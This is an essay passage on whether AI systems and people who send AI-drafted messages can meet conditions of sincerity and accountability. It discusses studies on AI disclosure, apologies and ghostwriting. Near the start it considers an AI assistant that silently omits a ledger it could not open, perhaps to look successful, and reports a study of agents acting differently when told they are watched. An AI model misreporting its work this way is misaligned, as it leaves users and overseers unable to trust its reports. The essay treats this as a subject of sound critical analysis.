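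Suppose the assistant can't open one of the ledgers and sends Peter the totals without mentioning it. Every sentence in its email could be true, just as "My train was late" was true even though Joan had never planned to attend. But Joan's sentence was insincere only because she knew it would mislead Peter and used it for that purpose. The log can show that the model received an error message about the missing ledger, but not whether it left this out to look successful or because its training favoured short, confident summaries. If telling the model to report missing files stopped such omissions, that would slightly favour the second explanation. It wouldn't exclude the first, since someone hiding a problem may also admit it when asked directly. Either way, Peter shouldn't infer from the assistant's silence that everything went well.

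Proof by conduct also assumes that a speaker behaves in much the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) tested something close to this in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*. They had groups of four agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, debate whether artificial intelligence is conscious, in a hundred sessions of ten rounds each. They told some groups that university researchers were observing and evaluating them, and others that nobody was. Between the first and last rounds, the variety of the agents' vocabulary grew by about 25% on average in the groups told that university researchers were observing, and by about 21% in those told that nobody was. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo describe the pattern as "functional strategic action".

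That difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The only significant difference, about 18% in vocabulary, was between agents told they had evaluators and agents told that their audience was researchers but that nobody was monitoring them. The agents also took much the same philosophical positions in every condition. Choosing more varied words for an examiner isn't strategic action in any sense that matters here, since job applicants can do it while believing everything they say. A change in what agents claimed or did when they seemed to be alone would be much more worrying, and this experiment found no sign of one.

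### Whether the reasons hold up

Accountable speakers can also give reasons when someone challenges them. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, examined how well models do this with moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas and collected each model's verdict, the reasoning it produced beforehand and the justification it gave afterwards. Another model identified the type of argument in each text, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and wrote the critical questions that this type invites, which the original model then had to answer. Two judge models scored whether the claims in the answers were reasonable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

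The models did well overall. Their answers were almost always relevant, and a model contradicted itself or abandoned its argument in only about 2% of the scored defences. More often, it weakened its original claim by adding "may" or "might". Henselmans and colleagues point out that this weakening counts as a failing only because nobody was there to receive the answer. In a real disagreement, giving ground can be a step towards agreement, which is one reason they want tests in which a model has to justify itself to someone its decision affects. The scoring is also open to dispute because both judge models were among the nine tested, although human reviewers settled the cases in which the two disagreed about whether a defence had failed.

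Their comparison of reasoning with justification matters more for accountability. It covers eight of the models and leaves out GPT-5.4, because OpenAI encrypts that model's reasoning. In a fifth to two-fifths of dilemmas, depending on the model, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning. Models often reached a verdict by weighing values and then defended it by its consequences. The reasoning also held up slightly better under questioning than the justification did. So when Peter asks the assistant why it recommended delaying a payment, he may get a good argument that played no part in producing the recommendation. Even the reasoning may not help him, since earlier studies that Henselmans and colleagues cite found that a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reflect what determined its answer.

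People also come up with reasons after deciding. Joan may decide on a hunch and find her reasons on the way to the meeting. But once she has given them to Peter, she is committed to them, and he can ask her why if she ignores them next time. The assistant is not committed to the reasons it gave him unless somebody has built a record of them into the software.

### Condition by condition

The assistant comes closest to meeting Habermas's conditions in the case of truth. "The accounts close on Monday" is supposed to be true, the assistant can point to the ledger entry, and Peter can dispute the evidence with it about as well as he could with Joan. But he doesn't get a speaker's guarantee. If he relies on the date, he is trusting either a source with a good record, as he does with a railway timetable, or the company that chose to install the assistant.

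The assistant can also follow the office's norms and explain them. But a rightness claim presupposes a relationship between speaker and hearer that makes the speech act appropriate. The assistant has only the permissions its operators have given it, such as permission to release figures to staff in Peter's grade. If Peter objects that it should not have emailed them to the director, he needs to argue with whoever set the permissions.

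Whether a model can meet the sincerity condition depends on what the sentence expresses. "I'll email you the figures" expresses an intention, and Habermas asks only that the intention show itself in what the speaker does next. If a model regularly does what it writes it will do, this part of the test now applies to it, and Monti's 2024 argument no longer rules it out. Statements of belief fall between intentions and apologies. The work on internal states suggests that an output could fail to match what the model in some sense registers as true, and researchers can look for that mismatch directly, which they can't do with Joan. Nothing suggests that a model feels regret, so no conduct could show that its "I'm sorry" is sincere.

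The assistant falls furthest short on accountability. It can give reasons, though not always the ones that produced its answer. Peter may not be able to return to the same speaker, because the developer can replace the model and keep the name. The assistant also can't take on the consequences of making a promise. If the figures don't arrive on Monday, Peter will write to whoever runs the software, and that person can trace the fault, send the figures by hand and apologise.

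## Whether a person can stand behind text a machine drafted

Suppose Joan didn't compose her apology to Peter. On Wednesday morning she typed a note into a chatbot, mentioning Peter, the review she had missed and the Friday deadline, and the model turned it into this:

> Peter, I'm so sorry I missed Tuesday's review. I know it left you exposed, and I've been thinking about it ever since. You'll have the full reconciled figures by Friday, and I'll make sure this never happens again.

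Joan sends the draft under her own name. The model can't regret missing a review or keep a promise to Peter, so if anyone has apologised to him, she has. Whether she was sincere depends partly on what happened between when she received the draft and when she sent it.

### Words from other people

Long before language models existed, people delivered words they hadn't written. On 28 January 1986, after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew, Ronald Reagan addressed the country on television with a speech written by Peggy Noonan. Its most famous phrases came from a sonnet by a young pilot who died in the Second World War. Yet hardly anyone would say that Noonan, rather than Reagan, offered condolences to the families.

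The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) observes in *Forms of Talk* that the word "speaker" covers several roles. The animator utters the words, the author chooses the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is the person whose position the words state and who has to stand by them. In casual conversation one person usually fills all these roles, so we rarely notice the difference. It becomes obvious when a simultaneous interpreter voices an official's speech, which a member of staff may have written.

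| | Who utters or sends the words | Who words them | Whose position they state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan's Challenger speech | Reagan | Noonan | Reagan |
| An interpreted speech | The interpreter | The official or a speechwriter, then the interpreter | The official |
| A solicitor's letter | The solicitor | The solicitor | Mainly the client |
| A birthday card | The sender | The card company | The sender |
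| Joan's apology | Joan | The model, from her note | Joan |

Secretaries have long drafted letters that bind their employers. A writer for the Theopolis Institute, a Christian study centre, gives the example of a bishop who signs a letter his secretary drafted. The bishop has made almost no effort but is fully responsible for the letter, as a merchant is for a contract that a clerk wrote out. When a solicitor writes a letter threatening to withhold rent, the client is the principal, but the solicitor also has professional duties that limit what the letter can contain.

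A birthday card differs from the other cases because the recipient can see that the sender didn't write the verse. The sender claims only to have chosen it and to mean something like it. Many people are more interested in the handwritten line underneath. Peter can't tell from Joan's email whether she wrote it herself.

Ghostwriting makes people more uneasy. In an article that Stuff republished, an English professor who has written a history of ghostwriting describes a nineteenth-century sculptor who went to court to rebut the claim that his assistant had made his work. The judge accepted that an artist could honestly use a limited amount of mechanical help, and made him sculpt a bust on the spot to prove his skill. The test was sensible because buyers were paying for the sculptor's ability. A teacher marking an essay has a similar interest in who wrote it. Peter isn't assessing Joan's prose,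 so it matters much less to him whether she could have written the paragraph unaided.

But Goffman's author chooses the sentiments as well as the wording. Joan chose to apologise and to name Friday, and the model added that she had been thinking about the review ever since and that nothing like it would happen again. She is the principal for those additions too, because she sent them, although she may not have noticed them.

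### Speaking through a proxy

Philosophers use the term proxy assertion for cases in which one person or group asserts something through another speaker. Ludwig's example in *Proxy Assertion* is from March 2017, when Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones and Obama denied it through a spokesman, Kevin Lewis. Butlin and Viebahn don't think language models can make assertions of their own, but they accept that people can use them to generate proxy assertions. Nickel had argued earlier, in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, that software that generates language can serve as a proxy speaker for people and companies. One of his examples is a program that gives doctors a morning report on a baby in intensive care.

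Joan's chatbot is less of a proxy than Lewis was. Lewis issued the statement himself, whereas the chatbot, like a speechwriter, gave Joan a draft and she decided whether to send it. A program is closer to a proxy when someone sets it to answer all their messages and never reads its replies.

How far such replies commit the person depends on what they authorised. Garcia-Godinez argues in a 2026 article on proxy responsibility that the person who authorises a proxy's action is its author, but isn't automatically responsible for everything the proxy does on their behalf. If Joan lets an assistant manage her diary and it accepts a meeting with Peter on Monday, she has accepted the meeting. If it also promises him a share of her bonus, she can reasonably say it had no authority to do so. Peter may still have a complaint if she gave him no way of knowing the limits of that authority.

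An apology can't be delegated in this way. If the assistant notices on its own that Joan missed the review and writes to Peter that she is sorry, she doesn't know the message exists. She could later endorse the message, but until then nobody has expressed regret to Peter, even if she feels it. Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication*, warn that people can slide from delegating their communication to being replaced in it without any clear signal of the change. They interviewed academic workers soon after ChatGPT appeared and found them less concerned about its mistakes than about what kind of participant it had become.

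People can also pass on a machine's words without adopting them. Carrigan, in *Don't be a meat proxy for an LLM*, quotes a complaint about colleagues who answer a question by pasting a chatbot's entire reply under the words "Claude said". Such a colleague is open about the source but doesn't vouch for the reply, and the person who asked has to check it.

### What adoption takes

A writer in Lawfare, discussing whether American free speech law should protect chatbot output, describes adopting a model's words as knowingly presenting them as one's own. Joan does this when she clicks "send", and that is enough to bind her. Peter can hold her to her promise for Friday even if she never read past the first line, just as he could if she had never intended to keep it.

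He also assumes that she means what she wrote and could explain it, and a signature doesn't make that true. For the message to be hers in this fuller sense, she has to read and understand it, agree with each claim, have the feelings and intentions it expresses, and be ready to answer for it.

If Joan read the draft properly, she would notice the word "reconciled", which accountants use for figures checked against an independent record, such as bank statements. She had meant to send provisional totals. If she skims the draft, she will promise Peter several days' more work than she intended, and he may pass that promise on to the director. Some senders can't read a draft properly on their own, for example when the model is writing in a language they barely know. Someone else can then understand the text on their behalf, as long as that person is willing to vouch for it. Similarly, the Civil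 Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report on the civil courts of England and Wales, considers whether courts need to enquire further if a human translator who has used AI is prepared to sign for the translation's accuracy.

Joan also needs grounds for each claim. The model had no information about the meeting when it produced "I know it left you exposed". Joan may have heard what happened from someone who was there, or she may know the director well enough to guess. If neither is true, she should cut the sentence or turn it into a question.

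Teachers who use AI face the same task. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026), thirteen teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, said they mostly gave a chatbot work they could check against something outside the model, such as a textbook or a marking scheme. One generated a twelve-question exam paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. Nine accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none would let AI draft the learning objectives, because they judged the rest of the lesson by them. Joan can likewise check Friday against the accounts calendar and ask the finance department whether the figures are hers to release.

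She has nothing comparable for "I've been thinking about it ever since". Only she knows whether this is true, and it isn't, because she had forgotten the review until Wednesday morning. This may be one reason eleven of the thirteen teachers did not use AI to encourage or comfort pupils. One of the other two would accept a draft after telling the model about the pupil's circumstances, and the other weighed the model's suggestions against what he knew about the pupil.

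Joan doesn't have to have felt everything in the draft before she read it. When she reads that she left Peter exposed, she might for the first time picture him in front of the director, and she might feel ashamed. She is then sincere when she sends the sentence, even though a program prompted the feeling. A friend could have prompted it too by asking, "Have you thought about what that was like for him?" To promise sincerely that it will never happen again, Joan would have to intend to keep the promise. Since trains break down and children fall ill, she would be wise not to promise this at all.

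Organisations find this particularly difficult. In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University emailed its students about taking care of each other. A line in tiny type at the bottom credited ChatGPT. Vanderbilt had put its name to the message and could answer for it, but one student complained that the university had used a computer "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". Vanderbilt apologised.

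Finally, Joan must be ready to answer for what she sends. Peter might ask how she knew about the director, or remind her of her promise in March, and she can't reply that the chatbot put that bit in. If she has taken the earlier steps, she won't need to, because her message will be close to this: "I'm sorry I missed Tuesday's review. I know it left you exposed. You'll have provisional figures by Friday."

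### Whether an adopted draft is as good as one's own words

Joan could have written those three sentences herself in less time. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay on the LessWrong forum, generalizes this into an argument against publishing AI text as one's own. It argues that if the text contains something surprising that you haven't investigated, you don't know enough to publish it. If you have investigated it, you can write something better yourself. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to publish it.

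The argument works fairly well for essays and forum posts, but not for apologies, because Peter doesn't need to learn anything surprising from Joan's message. Also, not everyone can write something better themselves. Someone with dyslexia, or someone writing to a landlord in a third language, may express their own view more accurately with help, provided they can check the result.

The essay also concedes that the objection weakens the more the writer changes the text. Thinking about a draft can improve it only if the writer would change it on finding a fault. On this view, Joan may adopt a draft without changing a word, as long as she would have changed it if something had been wrong. Peter can't tell from the message whether she would have.

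A deeper objection in the essay is that readers want to know how the writer thinks, which a person's own choice of words partly reveals. A similar concern arises with court documents. For pleadings and written arguments, the Civil Justice Council proposes that it is enough for a named lawyer to take professional responsibility, whether or not AI helped. Respondents to its consultation largely agreed, the law firm Weightmans reports in *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026). For witness statements at trial, however, the Council proposes that the lawyer declare that AI did not generate the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence.

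Witnesses already sign a statement of truth, which formally adopts every word. The Council still wants their own words because the court has to judge what they remember, and rephrasing a memory changes the evidence. Peter would similarly like to know how Joan sees what she did, and her own clumsy sentence would tell him more about that than a polished one she approved. But we don't expect people to apologise without help, and a letter that a friend has looked over is still an apology. So a draft that Joan adopts can be a sincere apology, though it gives Peter weaker evidence that she is sincere.

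### Sharing out the responsibility

Monti gives people who bring AI text into a discussion two duties. Under attribution, they should disclose that AI wrote it and who introduced it. Under answerability, they should be ready to respond when others challenge its claims, especially its claims to truth and sincerity. He calls such people "moral proxies" because they vouch for claims that the model can't vouch for. He calls text that nobody vouches for "rogue discourse". A person can fulfil one duty without the other. Joan fulfils the second if she stands by her apology, even if she doesn't tell Peter about the chatbot.

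Monti, though, thinks responsibility is spread among the companies, developers, users and people who share the text, and has to be assigned case by case according to who played the decisive part. In his view, a person who brings an AI draft into a public debate isn't solely responsible for it the way they would be if they had written it by hand, and the developers aren't responsible as if they had said it themselves.

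Blame can be shared. If a fault in the software changed "Friday" to "Thursday" in thousands of drafts, the developer would deserve some of the blame for the missed deadlines. But Peter also needs someone to answer him, and spreading that responsibility would weaken the guarantee. The developer has promised him nothing, so if Joan replied that she was only one of several responsible parties, he would no longer have anyone's word for the figures. Joan still owes Peter a full answer, and she can complain to the software company after she has put things right with him.

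Monti's position allows a person to stand behind text a machine drafted, since he holds the people who bring the text into the discussion answerable for it. Spreading responsibility makes more sense for the public debates he mainly has in mind, where a paragraph may pass through hundreds of accounts and nobody remembers who posted it first.

Ghostwriting shows how tempting it is to blame someone else for text published under one's own name. Kristi Noem, the former US Secretary of Homeland Security, blamed her ghostwriter for a passage in her memoir suggesting that she had met Kim Jong Un. The physician David Agus blamed his for plagiarism in his popular science books. Both may have been right about who introduced the error, but readers had bought the books because of the names on the cover. The Civil Justice Council similarly worries that making lawyers name the AI tool they used might suggest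 that responsibility had shifted from the lawyer to the tool.

Scientific journals had to settle the question early, after several papers listed ChatGPT as a co-author. *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authorship carries accountability, which a model can't take on. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a similar rule that May, explaining that chatbots can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. It holds human authors responsible for any material they produced with AI.

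The committee's definition of an author is closer to Goffman's principal than to his author. It requires people to have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the whole. A researcher who wrote none of the first draft can therefore qualify, but a professional writer who only drafted the paper can't. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if nobody can hold machines responsible for what they produce, this also limits how far their output can give people reasons to believe anything. An accountable person who checks a claim and makes it their own can fill that gap.

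### What people let through

Most participants in the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues left the AI's paragraph as it was, which raises the question of whether senders check their drafts. Over three experiments, 2,939 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals with and without AI. Another 11,091 people, who did not know that AI had written any of the paragraphs, rated them on 29 qualities. The main analysis left out cases where writers preferred their own version, so it covered only AI text that the writers were content to use.

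With AI, the writers seemed more confident, by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and more extreme in their opinions, by 4.5 points. Their paragraphs seemed 23 points more informative. The writers also seemed more optimistic and less angry, and readers more often thought they were well educated and had high incomes. These effects were smaller, but still present, when the model only rewrote a writer's complete paragraph. The effects were largest for people whose own writing was hesitant. Those whose unaided paragraphs were among the least confident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, compared with fewer than 3 for those near the top.

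When asked how far they would accept AI making their writing seem clearer, writers gave an average of 81 out of 100, compared with 35 for making their views seem more extreme. They may not have known this was happening, so in a further experiment the researchers showed some writers a warning before they edited the AI text and again before they chose a version. Some warnings mentioned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the text or preferred it.

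Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't help either. The researchers cut the exaggeration by more than half when they generated several versions and used trained models to pick the one likely to distort the writer's stance least. But writers then preferred the AI's version only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without this selection step, probably because the versions that made them seem less extreme also made them seem less confident and less clear.

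The exaggeration also affected how readers treated the writers. In a trust game, 802 new readers each received 20p per round and decided how much to pass to the writer of a paragraph. They were told that the writer would receive triple that amount and could return some. Readers passed on about 1.6p more when AI had helped with the paragraph. The difference was 2.5p where AI had changed the impression of the writer most, and only 0.6p where it had changed it least. In a separate experiment with almost 8,000 readers, AI paragraphs shifted opinions more than human ones, but only where the distortion was large. Because the researchers set the returns in the trust game, it measures how much readers trusted the writers but can't show whether the writers deserved that trust.

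These results suggest that approving a draft is weak evidence of endorsing each claim in it. A writer can agree with the gist of a paragraph and still approve a "clearly" where she would have written "probably". The text then expresses more certainty than she has, and a sincerity claim covers how strongly someone believes something. But a false impression is not always a failure of sincerity. Readers may infer from fluent prose that the writer has a high income without her having claimed one.

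The results don't show that the writers failed to adopt the text, let alone that they were dishonest. Some of those who thought the AI's version reflected their opinion better than their own may well be right, since people who write awkwardly can seem less sure of themselves than they are. Others may have read the model's reasons and been persuaded by them. But Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own descriptions of their views and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. People's sense that a text describes them is also unreliable. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same character sketch, taken mostly from an astrology book, and presented it to each of them as personal. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5.

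Joan may read more carefully than the participants did because she has to face Peter on Thursday, but her draft also contains claims about her feelings, which are harder to check than claims about policy. The experiment's warnings also described only what AI tends to do. They didn't prompt people to consider whether they would defend a particular sentence, as Joan would be doing if she stopped at "I've been thinking about it ever since" and deleted it.

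## When concealing AI drafting wrongs the recipient

Suppose Joan tells the chatbot that Peter had to face the finance director alone, and the draft comes back with a sentence she hadn't thought of: "You ended up apologising for work that was mine." She sees that it is true and feels ashamed. She cuts everything she doesn't mean, keeps this sentence and sends the message. The sentence affects Peter more than the word "sorry" does, because it seems to show that she has imagined what the meeting was like for him. He forgives her, and she never mentions the chatbot.

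Nothing in the message is false, and Joan has adopted it, since she understands it, means it and is ready to answer for it. Peter might still feel cheated if he found out. The following argument tries to say why in Habermas's terms:

1. Peter takes the wording of the apology as evidence of what Joan thinks and feels.
2. Joan knows that he does.
3. Peter would judge the apology differently if he knew that a language model had drafted it.
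4. Joan keeps quiet about the model in order to preserve his judgment.
5. Joan is therefore acting strategically while appearing to seek an understanding.

The conclusion describes concealed strategic action, but hiding an aim doesn't always wrong anyone, as with the surprise party. Joan wronged Peter only if he could also reasonably object to the concealment once he knew about it.

### What the wording tells Peter

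Joan can't prove her regret by announcing it. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) describes how people in this position give others evidence of what they think or feel by doing things that would be difficult or pointless for someone who thought or felt differently.

An apology can show that the person apologising cares about the relationship. Thinking through what you did to someone takes attention, which everyone has in limited supply, and a person who didn't value the relationship would probably use it elsewhere. An apology can also show that the person understands the offence, by saying who did what to whom, what harm followed and which norm they broke. Wojtowicz and DeDeo borrow this idea from cryptography, where people can show that they know a secret by doing something that would be very hard without it. They think a successful apology needs to show both care and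 understanding, so a heartfelt message that misdescribes the offence fails, and so does an accurate one that looks dashed off.

Peter takes the sentence about apologising for Joan's work as a sign that she spent time on him and understood his position. She did understand it by the time she clicked "send", but he is wrong about how she came to understand it. He has less reason to expect her to see the problem coming next time if she needed a chatbot to point it out than if she had worked it out herself.

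The argument works only for wording that someone who hadn't thought or felt much would be unlikely to produce. Peter learns nothing about Joan's regard for him from "Kind regards", and he learns little from "I'm sorry I missed Tuesday's review" except that she thinks she owes him an apology.

### What would change if he knew

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you message from a close friend or an application to be their nanny. ChatGPT had drafted all the emails. Zhu and Molnar told some participants that Alex had written every word, and others that Alex had generated the whole email with AI and changed nothing. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and thoughtfulness. On a combined scale with an average of about zero, Alex scored 0.39 when described as the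 writer and −0.94 when described as having used AI.

That is a large difference, but it concerns a sender who changed nothing. Peter would probably be kinder to Joan if he knew she had read the draft closely and cut half of it, but he would still have to revise what he had concluded from her best sentence.

A New Zealand judge, Tom Gilbert, had to make a similar revision when sentencing a woman for arson. She had written apology letters to him and to her victims. According to ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI*, he asked two AI tools to "draft me a letter for a judge expressing remorse for my offending" and recognised the result. The Lawyer Mag's *Christchurch District Court judge flags arsonist's AI-generated apology* reports that the woman confirmed she had used AI. Remorse can reduce a sentence, Futurism notes, so he had a professional reason to care whether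 the letters showed any.

The judge questioned whether she was truly remorseful. But a letter that anyone can get by typing one line doesn't show whether its sender feels remorse, so the judge was more or less where he would have been without it. Similarly, if Peter learns about the chatbot, he loses some evidence that Joan understood him, but he would be going too far if he concluded that she didn't care.

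### Why senders keep quiet

Joan acts strategically only if she knows what Peter infers from her words, and many senders may not know what their recipients infer. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave each of 727 Americans a description of someone using AI to write something such as a cover letter, tutorial or blog post. Participants imagined being either the reader or the writer and said whether the writer needed to disclose the AI's help. The odds of saying yes were about 80% lower for those who imagined being the writer. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers give themselves too much credit for the result and so overlook the AI's share.

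When the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it, readers thought disclosure less necessary, but writers thought it slightly more necessary. Writers therefore seem to be poor judges of what their readers want to know. If it never occurs to Joan that Peter would care that she used AI, she may be thoughtless, but she isn't manipulating him.

Joan might also know that Peter would care but have some other reason for saying nothing. The drop in ratings that Zhu and Molnar measured gives senders a motive to hide their use of AI, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Disclosure Matters at Every Level* calls silence the rational choice from a purely self-interested point of view. But senders who have this motive may not be acting on it. People leave out most of what they could say about how they wrote something, and someone with dyslexia may not want to explain why she needed help.

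Joan's motive would become clearer if Peter wrote back, "That line about apologising for your work really got to me. How did you know?" If she tells him about the chatbot, her earlier silence was probably innocent. If she accepts the compliment, she is letting him keep a judgment she knows is mistaken.

Even then, she is acting strategically only about the credit for one sentence. She regrets missing the review, wants Peter to accept an apology she means, and will answer for it. The argument's conclusion should therefore be narrower than it first appears, and Peter's complaint is less serious than it would be if she had feigned the apology.

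### A true feeling and a false demonstration

Sahebi and Montefiore (2026), in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, help to identify Peter's mistake. They use the philosopher John Danaher's classification of deception by robots, which has three types: deceiving people about the outside world, pretending to have thoughts, feelings or abilities that one lacks, and hiding those one has. In their main example, your mother's oldest friend gives a moving eulogy at the funeral, and you later learn that AI wrote all of it.

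Sahebi and Montefiore point out that you may be right to believe that the friend wished your mother well, but you are wrong to believe that the speech demonstrated it. They count this as deception about the outside world, because the speech didn't come from where you thought it did. Similarly, Peter is right about Joan's regret but wrong about where her sentence came from.

Sahebi and Montefiore argue that when people present personal writing as their own, they signal that they wrote it and that they endorse it. Concealing the AI's part then deprives others of information they need to form true beliefs, which is wrong if they deserve that information. Sahebi and Montefiore say that this depends on the social norms of the practice, which change.

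They also call it deceptive to tidy up meeting notes with AI and say nothing when a colleague admires the notes, although they think this is usually permissible. Calling it deceptive seems too strict. They define a deceptive act, roughly, as trying to get someone to believe something you know is false, and a person who accepts a passing compliment may not be trying to do that. Someone who stays silent can leave a false belief in place without trying to produce it, so Joan's reason for staying silent matters.

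### Doing it oneself

Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, thinks concealment isn't the main problem. In Battisti's example, Jamie is arguing by text message with a partner, Kia. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reads its replies and sends them to Kia. They express what Jamie wants to say better than Jamie could, and the couple make up. Battisti argues that Kia might still have been unhappy if Jamie had told her about ChatGPT, so secrecy can't be the whole problem.

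A lack of effort or commitment can't explain why concealing AI drafting wrongs the recipient, either. Some people apologise well with little effort, and nobody holds it against them. Someone who feels clumsy with words might use ChatGPT because the relationship matters so much to them.

Battisti's own explanation is that Jamie's messages lack "second-person authenticity", which the other person in the relationship assesses. It has two conditions. The person must perform the action themselves, including the thinking and feeling needed to bring it about, and the action must fit the character they have shown their partner over time. (The second condition leaves room for change, so a shy man who takes acting classes doesn't become inauthentic when he starts speaking up.)

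Battisti then distinguishes two kinds of obligation between partners. If you have agreed to mow the lawn and are bad at it, you can pay a gardener, because your partner wants a mown lawn. If your partner's sister dies, you can't pay a psychologist to do the consoling for you, even though the psychologist would do it better. Battisti puts apologies in the same category as consoling. Jamie would fail to meet the obligation even if ChatGPT had analyzed all the couple's messages and imitated Jamie perfectly, because Jamie wouldn't have gone through the process of deciding what to say.

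The contrast between the gardener and the psychologist is convincing, but it is less clear that Joan is like someone who hires a psychologist. She felt ashamed and thought about Peter's afternoon, though only after reading the draft. Battisti does not object to a chatbot that asks questions to help people understand their feelings before they talk to their partner. If the chatbot had asked Joan, "Who had to explain the missing figures?", she would presumably have met Battisti's first condition. It would be odd if she failed it because the chatbot stated the same thought instead. The condition would be more plausible if it required people to do the thinking and feeling before they send the message, not necessarily before it is drafted.

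Battisti accepts that the argument also counts against friends who tell you exactly what to text your partner. Many people will find this too strict, but it is at least consistent. Battisti adds that AI makes the problem more common because it is always available and rarely refuses.

Concealment still matters on Battisti's account. Which tasks partners must do themselves depends on what they can reasonably expect of each other, and this varies between couples. Kia might not mind ChatGPT's help, particularly if Jamie would otherwise storm off, but she can't decide whether she minds unless she knows about it.

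### An email that hid nothing

After the Michigan State shooting, the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Peabody College, Vanderbilt's school of education, sent an email that caused offence even though it disclosed the AI's part. The note at the bottom read "paraphrased from OpenAI's ChatGPT", according to the article in Stuff. The students knew about the AI because the office had told them. The concealment argument doesn't apply, since the office wasn't keeping their good opinion by staying silent.

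The students were angry because the office hadn't given them its attention. Samuel Lu told The Vanderbilt Hustler (*Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, 2023) that it was hard to take the message seriously when the sender hadn't taken the time to put "genuine thoughts and feelings into words". The email's errors and omissions supported his complaint. It referred to "recent Michigan shootings", although there had been only one, and apart from a single mention of Peabody it included nothing specific to Vanderbilt. The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email* reports that it also didn't say where students could go for support. One student who complained had a younger sister at Michigan State. Anyone who had spent ten minutes thinking about students like him would probably have caught some of these problems.

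According to BuzzFeed News' *Vanderbilt University Staff Apologized For Using AI To Write An Email*, the college's dean, Camilla Benbow, said she and the university's administrators hadn't known about the email before it went out, and two deans stepped back from the office while she reviewed what had happened.

Weirich's *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing* (2023) argues that the absence of a human author wasn't the main problem. A recipient has similar cause for complaint when a teenager's mother writes his apology, or when a man sends a new partner an old love letter that he wrote himself but without thinking of her. Weirich holds that writing a thank-you note is itself an act of appreciation, so the note loses some of its meaning when nobody writes it.

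The students' objection to the email was sound, but it also applies to many official condolences that people wrote without AI. As Weirich points out, university staff normally write such letters by finding similar ones and adapting them. A member of staff who had copied an old letter without thinking might have produced much the same email, and probably nobody would have complained, because nobody would have known.

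Delegating attention to a chatbot and concealing its help are therefore separate faults. If Joan had sent the chatbot's first draft unread, with a note saying that ChatGPT wrote it, Peter would have known where it came from but had no sign that she had thought about him. In the version where Joan felt ashamed, she did think about him but let him believe she had needed no prompting. Disclosing the help would correct that belief, but it wouldn't make up for sending a draft without thinking about him.

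### Sincerity and the origin of the words

Joan could reply that sincerity concerns her state of mind. She claimed to be sorry, and she is. She could add that Noonan wrote Reagan's Challenger speech and people don't call him insincere for it, so it shouldn't matter who worded an email.

She is right that the sincerity claim covers her regret and not how her sentences were written. But Peter can have a complaint even if her claim is true. Suppose a man with an engineering degree loses his certificate and forges a new one for a job application. He does have the degree, but the employer treated the certificate as independent evidence of it, and it wasn't. Reagan's listeners weren't misled in this way, since most adults know that presidents have speechwriters.

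Joan's case is milder than forgery because an apology, unlike a certificate, doesn't state who produced it. Peter relies on custom when he assumes that Joan worded it herself. His complaint is therefore only as strong as that custom, which is stronger for a long personal letter than for a two-line note sent between meetings.

The objection also assumes that a text gives an accurate impression of the sender who approves it. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, readers rated writers about 9 points more hopeful and 4.5 points friendlier, on 100-point scales, when reading AI paragraphs the writers had approved than when reading the writers' own words. Something similar may happen with apologies. Joan might mean every sentence and still seem warmer than she feels, without lying or noticing the difference.

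### The spellchecker

People don't usually add a note to an email saying that software corrected the spelling, and it would be tiresome if they did. So Joan might ask why she has to mention using a chatbot.

Peter concludes almost nothing about Joan from her spelling. Sahebi and Montefiore observe that spellchecking is trivial in most situations but wouldn't be at a spelling bee, where the audience came to judge spelling. Whether Joan should mention a tool depends on whether it did the part of the work that Peter draws his conclusions from. This also explains a finding by Glikson and Asscher, which Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite. People thought an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI, but not when the writer had used it only to correct spelling or grammar.

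Participants in Fang and colleagues' study drew a similar line. Among those who took the reader's role, the odds of calling disclosure necessary were about two and a half times as high when the writer had used the AI's text with few changes, and about half as high when the writer could have produced something comparable alone. The writer's effort made no significant difference. This fits Battisti's view that laziness isn't the problem, but fits less well with Wojtowicz and DeDeo's emphasis on effort. However, Fang and colleagues asked only whether the writer should disclose, not what readers concluded about the writer's feelings.

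Translation is harder to classify, because the software chooses every word but the writer still decides what to say. Battisti thinks it can even strengthen a relationship between partners who don't share a first language. If Joan wrote her apology in Polish and had software translate it, Peter would lose little by not knowing, though he might overestimate her English.

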